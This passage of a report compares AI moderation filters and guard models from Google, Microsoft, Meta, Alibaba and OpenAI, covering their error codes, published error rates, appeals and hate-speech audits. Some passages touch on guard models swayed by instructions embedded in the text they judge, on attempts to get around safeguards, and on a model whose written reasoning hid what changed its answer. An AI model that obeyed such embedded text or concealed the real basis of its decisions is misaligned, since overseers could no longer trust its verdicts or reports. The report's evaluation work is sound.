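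The code still narrows down the possible causes. A user who replied in the thread suggested removing the name, which fits the celebrity code. Perhaps the filter matched "John Smith" to someone famous, such as the Jamestown colonist or the former leader of Britain's Labour Party. The same user suggested that "determined" or "sharp suit" might have set off the filter, but the code makes that unlikely. The user also recommended a more relaxed safety setting, which wouldn't have helped much because mkcoder had already chosen the least strict of the three documented levels.

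A developer can test this by changing one thing at a time. If the prompt works without the name, the name was probably the cause. If it also works with an invented name, the filter is reacting to this specific name, not to any full name paired with a description of a face. Each version needs several runs because the generated faces will differ.

A second possibility is that Imagen drew faces that resembled somebody. The error message suggests this, because it refers to the filter removing the *images*. But the table has a different code for a celebrity in an image, so either the message or the table is misleading here. The repeated runs would help here too, because the faces are the likelier cause if the same prompt fails on some runs and passes on others. A third possibility is that the project lacked permission, since Google's table for Veo uses the celebrity codes for projects without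 approval to depict prominent people.

Google withheld the score, so mkcoder couldn't tell a borderline match from a confident one. It didn't name the person the filter had matched, which left mkcoder no way to object that this was a different John Smith. It also didn't give the text of the rule. If the rule covers any name shared with a celebrity, the block was correct under Google's policy, though useless to the developer. Google may have a good reason to withhold some of this, since a list of matched names would help people who want fake pictures of celebrities. But they can already find out which names pass by trial and error, so secrecy protects the filter less than it might seem.

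Another developer in the same thread got a more useful error message, though it contained no code. A prompt for a dog walking in a park worked, but it failed once the developer added a man to walk the dog. According to the error message, only customers with Google's approval could generate people. The message also named the setting responsible and suggested contacting a Google representative.

### Blocks under "Other"

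Google describes its "other" category only as miscellaneous safety issues. Its sample error for a blocked Imagen prompt attributes the block to "sensitive words" and gives the code 42876398, for "other". A developer can't tell from this which word caused the block or which rule it broke, so they can only delete words until the prompt passes. The celebrity code at least gives them an idea of which word to remove first.

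The text service also has a block reason called OTHER. Google's examples of what it covers are the prompt's language and "other harmful content". Anyone who counts OTHER blocks as safety decisions will therefore include some prompts that broke no rule and only needed translating into a supported language. A separate code covers blocks whose reason is unspecified.

Every list of categories probably needs an "other" category for rare cases. A small one would do little harm, but Google doesn't publish how many blocks fall into its own. Under the American credit rules described earlier, a lender could not give such a code as its reason for refusing a loan.

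### Severity levels on Azure

Microsoft now calls its content filters guardrails. Microsoft sorts harmful content into hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each one as safe, low, medium or high. Unlike OpenAI's scores, these levels express how bad the content is, not how sure the classifier is. If a classifier is certain that a story is mildly violent, the right level is still low. Microsoft's examples for violence in text show the range:

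| Level | Some of what it covers | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Violent words in harmless uses | "You are the bomb!" |
| Low | Violence in fiction, personal experiences of violence | A claim that physical punishment doesn't harm children |
| Medium | Graphic violence, threats, instructions for violent acts | Advice to shoot a stranger in another city |
| High | Terrorist propaganda, planning of attacks | A plan to bomb a hospital |

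The coffee sentence from the first section should therefore be safe.

By default, Azure blocks text at medium severity and above. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers can instead block text at low severity and above, or only at high severity, and can choose separately for each category and for prompts and answers. Microsoft's model catalog documentation gives the stricter low cut-off as the default for image models in one type of deployment. One current page reverses the names of the settings, labelling the low cut-off "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", although a low cut-off blocks more.

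Microsoft lists historical references to the Holocaust as medium-severity violence, even when they don't endorse it, so the default setting could block a pupil's homework question. On the same page, Microsoft also lists history as a safe context, and it's unclear which rule the classifier follows. The low level for hate includes praise or protection of an identity group, and one of Microsoft's image examples is a campaign against hate speech. A customer who chose the strictest setting to protect minorities might also block content that supports them.

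In Microsoft's self-harm category, the example of low severity is a plea for advice from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide. The default setting allows this message, but the strictest setting blocks it. Wishes or fantasies about suicide count as medium, so the default could block a message from someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die. Requests for advice on how to self-harm also count as medium. An Azure customer would see "self-harm, medium" for both and would need a further check to tell them apart, because Azure lacks OpenAI's separate categories for intent and instructions.

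### What Azure returns with a block

A blocked prompt on Azure produces an HTTP 400 error with the code `content_filter`. A blocked answer has `content_filter` as its finish reason, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

If the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without filtering. The response looks successful, and only an error note in the filter results shows that no check took place. Mistral AI's customers can have the request blocked instead, but an Azure customer who wants this has to look for the note and discard the answer.

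According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the annotation for each of the four categories gives the severity level and a true-or-false value for whether the filter blocked the content. The prompt and the answer have separate annotations, so a developer can tell which of them was blocked and for which category. The annotations for these categories contain no numerical score or explanation, and don't mark the passage that caused the problem. Customers also can't set a cut-off between medium and high.

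Azure can return annotations even for severity levels that the customer has chosen not to block, which helps with measuring errors. A customer that blocks only high-severity content can log the medium-severity items it lets through and have people review a sample to estimate how many harmless messages a stricter cut-off would block before adopting it. Google's text service returns no data for such a test at its default setting.

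Annotations don't explain every block. CodeKidz (2024), in *Does no one care about these absurd content restriction policies?*, posted an Azure error for a prompt about a basic stick figure. All four categories were rated "safe" and none was marked as filtered, yet the error message attributed the block to Microsoft's content filters. Azure has other filters, such as one for attempts to get around safeguards, and one of these may have been responsible. The developer learned no more about the reason than Google's "other" code would have provided. The report is two years old and concerns an earlier image model, so it may not describe how Azure behaves now.

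Azure users also confuse model refusals with filter blocks. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) asked Microsoft to investigate false positives on requests about medical appointments and a job portal. The violence and self-harm filters were already at their most permissive ordinary setting. The reply was a polite sentence declining to assist, whereas according to Azure's documentation, a filter block produces an error or a special finish reason. The model itself may well have refused, in which case a looser filter would make no difference.

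### Neither company's documentation gives an error rate

Google acknowledges in its documentation that its filters may block harmless content or miss harmful content, but gives no rate for either. It also suggests using a second Gemini model as a filter and calls false negatives from this method "extremely rare", without providing a figure or test to support that.

In a 2024 version of its *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, the service behind these filters, Microsoft argues that no accuracy estimate applies universally because performance depends on the customer's use and data. It tells customers to measure their own false positive and false negative rates.

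This is a fair point about precision, but a weaker reason to publish no figures at all. Microsoft could report recall and the false positive rate at each of its three cut-offs on a named test set, and customers could judge how closely the test set resembled their own traffic. It could also break these figures down by language. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers for the four categories in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, but doesn't say by how much.

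Microsoft suggests in its note that customers start with 50 texts or images per category, but they will need more than that to establish a low false positive rate. If a customer tested 50 harmless texts and the filter flagged none, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the customer would need about 3,000 harmless texts with no false flags. A later section covers outside researchers' measurements of some of these companies' errors on hate speech.

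### Contesting a block

In its error messages for Imagen, Google advises developers to rephrase the prompt, or to send feedback if the block seems wrong. It warns them not to include confidential information because people may read the feedback. That could make it hard to report a block on a prompt about a patient, for example. In its guidelines, Google describes feedback as a way to improve the product and doesn't promise to reply or reverse the block. Customers who want a different threshold can ask their Google Cloud account team.

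Microsoft accepts feedback through support tickets and a button in the part of its portal where developers try out models. Its instructions for reporting errors are more detailed than Google's. It first asks customers to compare the content with its published definitions and to try other severity settings or a custom category. If that fails, it asks them to send the support team the content, its context, the reason Azure gave and their own explanation of why it was wrong. The annotations supply part of this evidence, but the customer still has to work out what in the text caused the flag.

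Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the filter for any of the four harm categories. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who belong to an eligible program or are managed by one of its account teams.

Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described a startup that handles sensitive material. The company had set its filters to block only high severity, but Azure still blocked one of its prompts. Bell's team found nothing in the text that seemed to deserve that rating. They removed everything that a filter might misread, and Azure blocked the prompt again. The startup then applied for modified guardrails. Microsoft rejected the application with the reason "Unmanaged" and added that it wasn't accepting applications to become a managed customer. Bell didn't publish the prompt, and Microsoft's reason concerned only the startup's customer status, so outsiders can't judge whether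 the block was right.

All these routes are for the developer who rents the model. The person who typed the prompt sees only what the developer chooses to show, and has to complain to the developer. Microsoft recommends in its note that customers provide their own human reviewers to help people whose content the filter wrongly flagged. Microsoft deals with users directly in its own consumer products, and a later section covers appeals over image creation in Bing.

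## Downloadable guard models with hazard codes or written explanations

Some companies publish guard models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Researchers can test the same models that businesses use, on any data they choose, so outsiders know far more about these models' errors than about those of Google's and Microsoft's filters. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it, so an auditor can re-run an old decision.

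Three of these models explain a block in quite different ways. Meta's Llama Guard returns a hazard code. Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has an extra label for disputed content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies the user's own policy and writes out its reasoning. The current versions all date from 2025. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. Researchers were still testing Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard in November 2026, alongside newer models such as Mistral AI's Shieldstral.

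### From a conversation to a verdict

A guard model is a language model, so it produces a verdict by predicting the next word from the words before it. Software first assembles a prompt, which for Qwen3Guard contains the task, the safety policy, the categories, the conversation and the required answer format. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's series, distinguishes the taxonomy, which lists the risks, from the guidelines, which define what is and isn't allowed for each risk. The guard model then generates its verdict, and the software acts on it.

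Like the hosted classifiers, a guard can check the user's message, the main model's answer or both. Checking only the answer gives the main model a chance to respond safely to a risky question. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that in some internal tests, checking messages prevented more violations than checking answers but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

The verdict is a word, but the model computes a probability for each word it might write, and anyone who runs the model can read these. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, converted them into a score:

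score = P(violating verdict) ÷ (P(violating verdict) + P(safe verdict)).

If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6 and "safe" 0.2 (invented figures), the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the company can set its threshold above or below that. The scores of guards that reason first cluster near zero or one, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the guard gives it.

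### Hazard codes, disputed content and custom policies

Llama Guard's codes come from a hazard taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 13 categories that Meta used to train Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 4 has the same 13 categories plus S14, which Meta added.

| Code | Hazard | Some of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Terrorism, murder, cruelty to animals |
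| S2 | Non-violent crimes | Fraud, theft, drug crimes, hacking, threats |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Sex trafficking, rape, sexual harassment |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Sexual abuse of children |
| S5 | Defamation | False claims likely to harm a living person's reputation |
| S6 | Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice |
| S7 | Privacy | Sensitive personal information that isn't public |
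| S8 | Intellectual property | Possible violations of someone's rights |
| S9 | Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, large explosives |
| S10 | Hate | Demeaning people for traits such as race or disability |
| S11 | Suicide and self-harm | Encouraging suicide, cutting or disordered eating |
| S12 | Sexual content | Erotica |
| S13 | Elections | False information about how, when or where to vote |
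| S14 | Code interpreter abuse | Attempts to misuse a model's tool for running code |

In Meta's sample, a question about making a bomb produces the word "unsafe" and, on the next line, the code "S9", with no further explanation. A code alone works reasonably well for S9, which is narrow, but S2 covers offenses ranging from vandalism to labor trafficking. S2 also covers threats, which OpenAI's hosted service puts under harassment, so an auditor who compares the two systems can't match their categories by name.

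Some codes depend on facts that the guard may not have. A statement is defamatory under S5 only if it is verifiably false, and Llama Guard can't look anything up. Meta acknowledges this limitation for defamation, intellectual property and elections, and recommends more complex systems for uses where these categories matter a great deal.

Qwen3Guard has eight categories for answers. A ninth, which applies only to users' messages, covers attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Qwen3Guard rates content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or if applications' policies might reasonably differ on it. A service blocks both controversial and unsafe content in strict mode, but only unsafe content in loose mode.

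The Qwen team had noticed that a guard became more or less tolerant depending on the proportion of safe examples in its training data. To create the middle label, "controversial", the team split the data in half, trained a stricter and a more lenient guard on each half, and used them to label the other half. It labelled an item controversial when the two guards disagreed. Because the label records disagreement between Qwen's own models, people don't necessarily disagree about the content it marks.

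Qwen3Guard writes its verdict, the category and, for answers, whether the main model refused. Qwen Team's sample output reads "Safety: Safe", "Categories: None" and "Refusal: Yes". The refusal line helps companies avoid counting refusals as harmful answers, a problem described earlier. On one test, the 4-billion-parameter version found 98.9% of refusals, and 90.7% of the answers it marked as refusals were correctly marked.

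The third model, gpt-oss-safeguard, has no fixed list of categories. The user writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks it. A company can therefore change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. In the typical setup described on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy is the system message (the standing instruction that precedes the conversation), and the reply ends in VIOLATION or SAFE. *TRACE* (2026) lists gpt-oss-safeguard as offering both explanations and custom categories, and Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard as offering neither.

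OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when the subject is nuanced, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier, or when explainable labels matter more than speed. OpenAI has a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, but uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content to send to it.

### One borderline request under each design

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My late father's phone is locked. How do I get past the passcode to save his photos?", and the company using gpt-oss-safeguard has a rule 4: "Do not help anyone get into a device without its owner's permission." The outputs below are illustrative and do not come from running the models.

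| Guard model | Invented output | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | unsafe, S2 | The guard chose non-violent crimes, presumably because of hacking |
| Qwen3Guard | Controversial, Non-violent Illegal Acts | Much the same, and that loose mode would allow the request |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | "The user wants to bypass a lock. The owner is dead and cannot give permission. Rule 4 has no exception for relatives. VIOLATION" | Which rule the guard cited, how it read the request and where the rule may have a gap |

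With only the code S2, the reviewer has to guess why the guard blocked the request. With the written reasoning, the company could add an exception for heirs and run the request again, or the user could contest the decision, for instance by explaining that they are the executor of the estate. Both responses assume that the written reasoning gives the actual reason for the block.

### The developers' own error figures

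Meta gives the most useful figures of the three developers. It tested Llama Guard 4 on answers from an in-house test set and published both error rates and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Llama Guard 4 on | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 31% | 11% | 61% |
| Seven other languages | 57% | 3% | 51% |
| Prompts with one image | 59% | 9% | 38% |
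| Prompts with several images | 39% | 9% | 52% |

These are averages over S1 to S13, with rare categories counting as much as common ones. Meta doesn't say what threshold it used. At the English rates, the model would catch 690 of the 1,000 harmful requests in the first section's example of a million, and wrongly flag about 110,000 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than Meta's test set, but the false positive rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold for half the flags to be correct.

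The Qwen report relies mainly on F1. It gives the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0% on seven English benchmarks of users' requests, using whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. The average is 86.2% in strict mode alone and 86.3% in loose mode alone, both slightly below the 87.0% of the best rival, PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard's lead on answers is sounder, since it beats every rival on average in either mode.

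The argument for using two modes is reasonable because benchmarks define harmful content differently. Strict mode scores 91.4% on the Aegis benchmark and 68.8% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, while loose mode scores 76.0% and 81.3%. A company could likewise choose the mode that suits its own policy. This shows that the middle label is useful, but a fair comparison would also have adjusted the rival models' thresholds.

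In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 100% on the requests in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behavior. HarmBench has no safe requests, as Ovalle and colleagues point out, so a guard that flagged everything would get the same score.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives gpt-oss-safeguard an accuracy of 46.3% for the 120b version and 43.6% for the 20b version. OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under all of them, so these figures understate its accuracy on a single policy. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of eight policies, with independent errors, would score 43%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the error rate for a single policy. On the same test, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 scored 43.2% and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

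OpenAI also reports an F1 of 82.9% for both versions on its 2022 dataset and about 79% to 80% on ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, but gives no false positive or false negative rates. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from a written policy.

These averages don't measure how well guard models resist instructions addressed to them in the text they judge. Meta warns that such instructions might change Llama Guard's behavior. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as an ordinary chatbot, a use it doesn't recommend, with messages that tried to make it print a forbidden phrase. The 120b version resisted 73% of the time and the 20b version 51%. The rates may differ when the model is classifying content.

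### The same models in other tests

The most recent detailed comparison comes from Reflection, which has its own guard model, Iris Content Guard. Ovalle and colleagues tested several guards on 3,195 requests and 4,338 answers in English. They published F1 scores and false-positive counts, and the miss rates below are calculated from those figures and the size of the test set.

| Guard model | Safe requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Safe answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
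|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 29.3% | 14% | 6.4% | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 5.9% | 50% | 1.7% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 4.8% | 35% | 10.1% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5.1% | 37% | 8.6% | 39% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 17.4% | 30% | 4.5% | 37% |
| Iris Content Guard | 11.6% | 9% | 5.8% | 5% |

On requests, strict Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b have similar F1 scores (78.4% and 76.5%), but Qwen3Guard flags six times as many safe requests and misses less than half as many harmful ones. The two Qwen3Guard rows also show that its error rates depend heavily on how the middle label is treated. Switching from strict to loose mode removes four fifths of the false positives on requests but more than triples the misses.

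Iris Content Guard had an advantage on this test because Reflection wrote the test and trained the guard using the same policy. Qwen3Guard follows its own policy. The other models received Reflection's policy, so a difference in rules explains less of their errors. The safe requests also include deliberately difficult gray-area cases, which probably make the false positive rates higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

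Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe answers. Under that limit, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught only 35.4% of harmful answers, while Shieldstral, which writes a one-word verdict without reasoning, caught 65.7%. At its normal setting, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught about 68% of harmful answers but flagged 10.1% of safe ones.

Rankings vary considerably from test to test. On the requests in four public benchmarks, Shieldstral had the highest average F1 of seven models. The team then removed the 16% of requests whose labels two of the tested models judged to conflict with Reflection's policy, and Shieldstral fell to sixth. *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces another rival guard, puts gpt-oss-safeguard-20b narrowly ahead of it on average F1. In *Exstill* (2026), a chip company's test on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard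 came first and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b trailed the company's own 4-billion-parameter guard on every average.

The wording of the policy may matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI measured an F1 of 82.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on its 2022 dataset, using its own policies. With Reflection's policy, the same model scored 61.9% on that dataset. The dataset's labels follow OpenAI's rules rather than Reflection's, and other details of the two tests may also have differed.

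Studies that use the same setup get similar figures. *RealGuard* (2026) reports results for Qwen3Guard and both recent Llama Guards on five benchmarks of answers, and most are within a point or two of those in Qwen's own report. Disagreements between studies therefore probably come more from their choice of tests and policies than from careless measurement.

Hu's benchmark, described in the first section, is one of the few by a researcher with no guard model to promote. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of the harmless examples and missed 34.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini, a small general-purpose model, flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. As with ShieldGemma, several guards missed more harm outside their documented categories, so a company should check the category list before looking at any score.

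### Other languages

Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of harmful answers in English and 57% in seven other languages, mostly European. Its false positive rate was 11% in English and 3% in the other languages. The model seems to flag fewer answers outside English, whether harmful or harmless, so a company that monitored only false positives might conclude that it worked better in those languages.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, though almost half of its training data is in Chinese or English. In its developers' test on toxic prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode had an F1 of 92.1% in English, 88.4% in Arabic and an average of 83.9% in thirty less widely tested languages. In loose mode, it scored 74.8% in English and 43.5% in Arabic. The model had evidently labeled much of the harmful Arabic text controversial, which loose mode counts as safe. A company that chose loose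 mode based on the English results would therefore get a much weaker filter in Arabic.

An outside check suggests similar gaps. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Qwen's guard with human judgments on 50 harmful prompts per language. The two agreed every time in Korean, 86% of the time in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. With only 50 prompts, the Swahili figure could be off by about 13 points either way, but the difference from Korean is too large to be chance.

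OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's general knowledge in 14 languages, but says this doesn't directly measure classification. It has not published a multilingual test of the model as a classifier. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety policies for African languages, reports an F1 of 97.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in English. It warns that English scores like this are a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with little training data.

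Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Llama Guard has no such category apart from elections. On a Chinese test of such requests that the Qwen Team built, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 88.6% in strict mode and Llama Guard 4's was 18.9%. Llama Guard 4's low score mostly reflects this difference in rules, and a newspaper outside China might well prefer it to Qwen3Guard.

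### Harmless requests that look harmful

Guard models are known to flag harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as one from a coffee drinker who would "kill" for a cup. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, includes harmless requests of this kind. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to "kill" a computer process. The guard in that paper, which reasons before it decides, flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless requests.

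Other guards do much worse on requests of this kind. *PGuard* (2026) reports that two earlier research guards had false positive rates of 17.4% and 22.4%, averaged over XSTest and a similar benchmark, OR-Bench. The rates for PGuard's own versions ranged from 6.1% to 15.4%, so small changes to one design can more than double the rate.

These benchmarks are designed to provoke false positives, so rates on ordinary messages should be lower. On a collection of real harmless traffic, versions of PGuard blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of text requests, and two versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more. These rates are still several times the roughly 1% that a service with millions of harmless requests can tolerate, and they show that a company can't blame a guard's false positives on trick questions alone.

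Published false positive rates for the same model vary widely between studies, so a single study is a poor guide to what a buyer should expect. On one of the two false positive measures in *Exstill*, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless items. In Reflection's test, the rate for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b was 4.8% on requests.

### Whether the written reasoning explains the verdict

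OpenAI says developers can use gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to understand its decisions, but warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including statements that don't reflect the policy the model was given. OpenAI did not reward or penalize the content of the reasoning in training. This removes one way training could have pushed the model toward reasoning that pleases its developers, but it doesn't make the reasoning accurate.

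Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that a guard's verdict sometimes contradicts its rationale. The guard may describe a harm and then answer "safe", or describe a harmless request and then answer "unsafe". They had a language model rate whether each rationale applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. Outputs with lower ratings had a lower F1. A mismatch between rationale and verdict is therefore a useful warning sign, and software can look for it without knowing the right answer.

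However, a consistent rationale does not guarantee a correct verdict. Two versions of Wang and colleagues' own guard had nearly identical consistency ratings on requests, 9.13 and 9.11, but F1 scores of 75.9% and 81.1%. The training method may be part of the reason. A larger model wrote the example rationales after being told the correct verdict, so the guard learned from arguments for a predetermined conclusion.

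It is harder to check whether the rule a guard cites is the one that decided its verdict. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built specifically to apply custom policies, did so in 36%.

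Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which should make no difference. Qwen3-4B's verdicts stayed the same about 80% of the time without written reasoning and 89% with it. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. This test and the deletion test both favor written reasoning, since it made verdicts depend more on the policy. They also show that a guard can cite a rule that its verdict didn't depend on. The researchers were promoting their own guard, and they did not run the deletion test on gpt-oss-safeguard, so its rate on that test is unknown.

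Written reasoning can also omit what actually determined the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that changed its answer to a moral question because the user had expressed an opinion. Its reasoning didn't mention that opinion until the researchers trained the model further. A guard could similarly react to a group's name or a single word such as "bypass" and then write a plausible argument about the policy.

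Defenders reply that written rationales can be useful without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict the first models' answers to related questions. About 7% of explanations from leading models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two very small models. The results suggest that explanations usually contain useful information, and that the small models companies favor as guards may give less reliable explanations, though the study did not test moderation decisions.

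*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* makes a practical case for written explanations. Easy decisions need speed, but in hard ones an explanation can point a human moderator to the relevant clause of a long policy. In the phone example, a reviewer would notice the missing exception for heirs even if rule 4 had not caused the block. But a fluent argument for a wrong verdict might also mislead the reviewer, which is not a risk when the model gives only the code S2.

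The reviewer also has to read the explanation. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item in Reflection's test, or roughly 1,300 words, while Qwen3Guard wrote 12 tokens. At its lowest setting, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote only 146 tokens, but it caught 40.6% of harmful requests with false positives limited to 5%, compared with 66.1% at the highest setting. Some of that drop may come from differences in the software used for the two tests. Li and colleagues' guard gives only a verdict and the number of the rule, as in "unsafe, policy 3".

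In an appeal, a rationale is best treated as a hypothesis to be checked. An auditor could delete rule 4, run the phone request again and see whether the verdict changes. If the guard still answered VIOLATION and no other rule applied, rule 4 was not the real reason. The auditor could also change one detail of the request at a time, as with the John Smith prompt, to see whether ownership affected the verdict. These checks are possible months later only if the company keeps the exact policy text, the model file and its settings.

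## Independent audits of commercial moderation services

Outsiders can't download the hosted classifiers of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, but they can send texts with known labels to these services and count the mistakes. Researchers call this a black-box audit because it relies only on inputs and outputs. One large audit compared how well five services detect hate speech. Another measured whether services wrongly flag text about some groups of people more often than other text.

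### Five services on the same texts

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five services with about five million queries between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The Google and Microsoft products have different categories from the Gemini and Azure filters described earlier, and the OpenAI model was a predecessor of omni-moderation.

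The texts were all in English and came from four public datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long online comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and hate expressed indirectly. ToxiGen also contains indirect hate, but a language model wrote much of it. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the share of hateful texts it missed.

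| Dataset | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 7.5% / 8.1% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |
| HateXplain | 44.2% / 20.0% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |
| SBIC | 12.9% / 25.1% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% |
| ToxiGen | 7.2% / 51.9% | 39.1% / 35.5% | 16.4% / 63.9% | 5.6% / 33.2% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

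Google's moderation service caught nearly all the explicit hate, but it flagged more than half of the harmless texts in three of the four datasets. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost none of the harmless texts but missed three quarters of the hate. Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where words such as "coward", "loser" and "gay" contributed to many of the errors.

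OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is doubtful. Half of the texts in this test were hateful, so a miss rate of 33.2% and a false positive rate of 5.6% would mean an accuracy of about 81%. The paper reports 70.3%, which fits a miss rate of about 54%. If the accuracy figure is correct, OpenAI missed slightly more of this indirect hate than Amazon did.

Perspective's good result on Civil Comments also needs a caveat because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. Hartmann and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Perspective's AUC was 97% on Civil Comments, in line with Jigsaw's own figures, and between 70% and 83% on the other datasets. Amazon's fell similarly, from 97% to between 73% and 79%. Amazon may have trained its model on Civil Comments, which is public, but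 outsiders cannot check this.

### What the services miss and what they wrongly flag

Implicit hate conveys a hateful meaning without slurs or threats. One sentence in ToxiGen links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. A milder, invented example is "Funny how things started going missing once that family moved in." Each word is harmless, so a classifier that looks for hateful words will find none.

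Counter-speech argues against hate and often has to repeat it, as in "Stop saying Muslims don't belong here" (also invented). Reclaimed terms are insults that members of a group use about themselves, often with pride, such as "queer" in "My queer friends and I are marching on Saturday." Both sentences contain words that a classifier associates with hate, but they aren't hateful.

To find out which words caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in the misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Group names contributed heavily to false positives. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the most influential words included "gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Positive or neutral words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to false negatives, so a hateful sentence with a friendly tone could pass.

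Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by type. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of each service's misses. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target group by an unusual name that the service apparently didn't recognize.

Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of the false positives, and the share for reclaimed terms ranged from none (Google and Perspective) to 10% (OpenAI). Neutral mentions of a group and descriptions of hateful subjects together accounted for more of the errors, at 22% for Perspective, 27% for OpenAI and 53% for Google. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech, which would require a test set of counter-speech.

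The researchers also swapped the name of one group for another in otherwise identical sentences. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The minority group wasn't always at a disadvantage, since "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test.

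The likely cause is the training data, as with OpenAI's early classifier. In the HateXplain sentences used for this test, people had labelled as hateful 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral name for a group and 97% of those that mentioned Muslims.

### Results for each target group

Hartmann and colleagues report most of their results for individual groups as AUC, with few false positive or false negative rates. For each group, they built a test set in which half of the texts concerned that group and half came from the dataset as a whole. Guessing would score about 50%. These are the results on ToxiGen:

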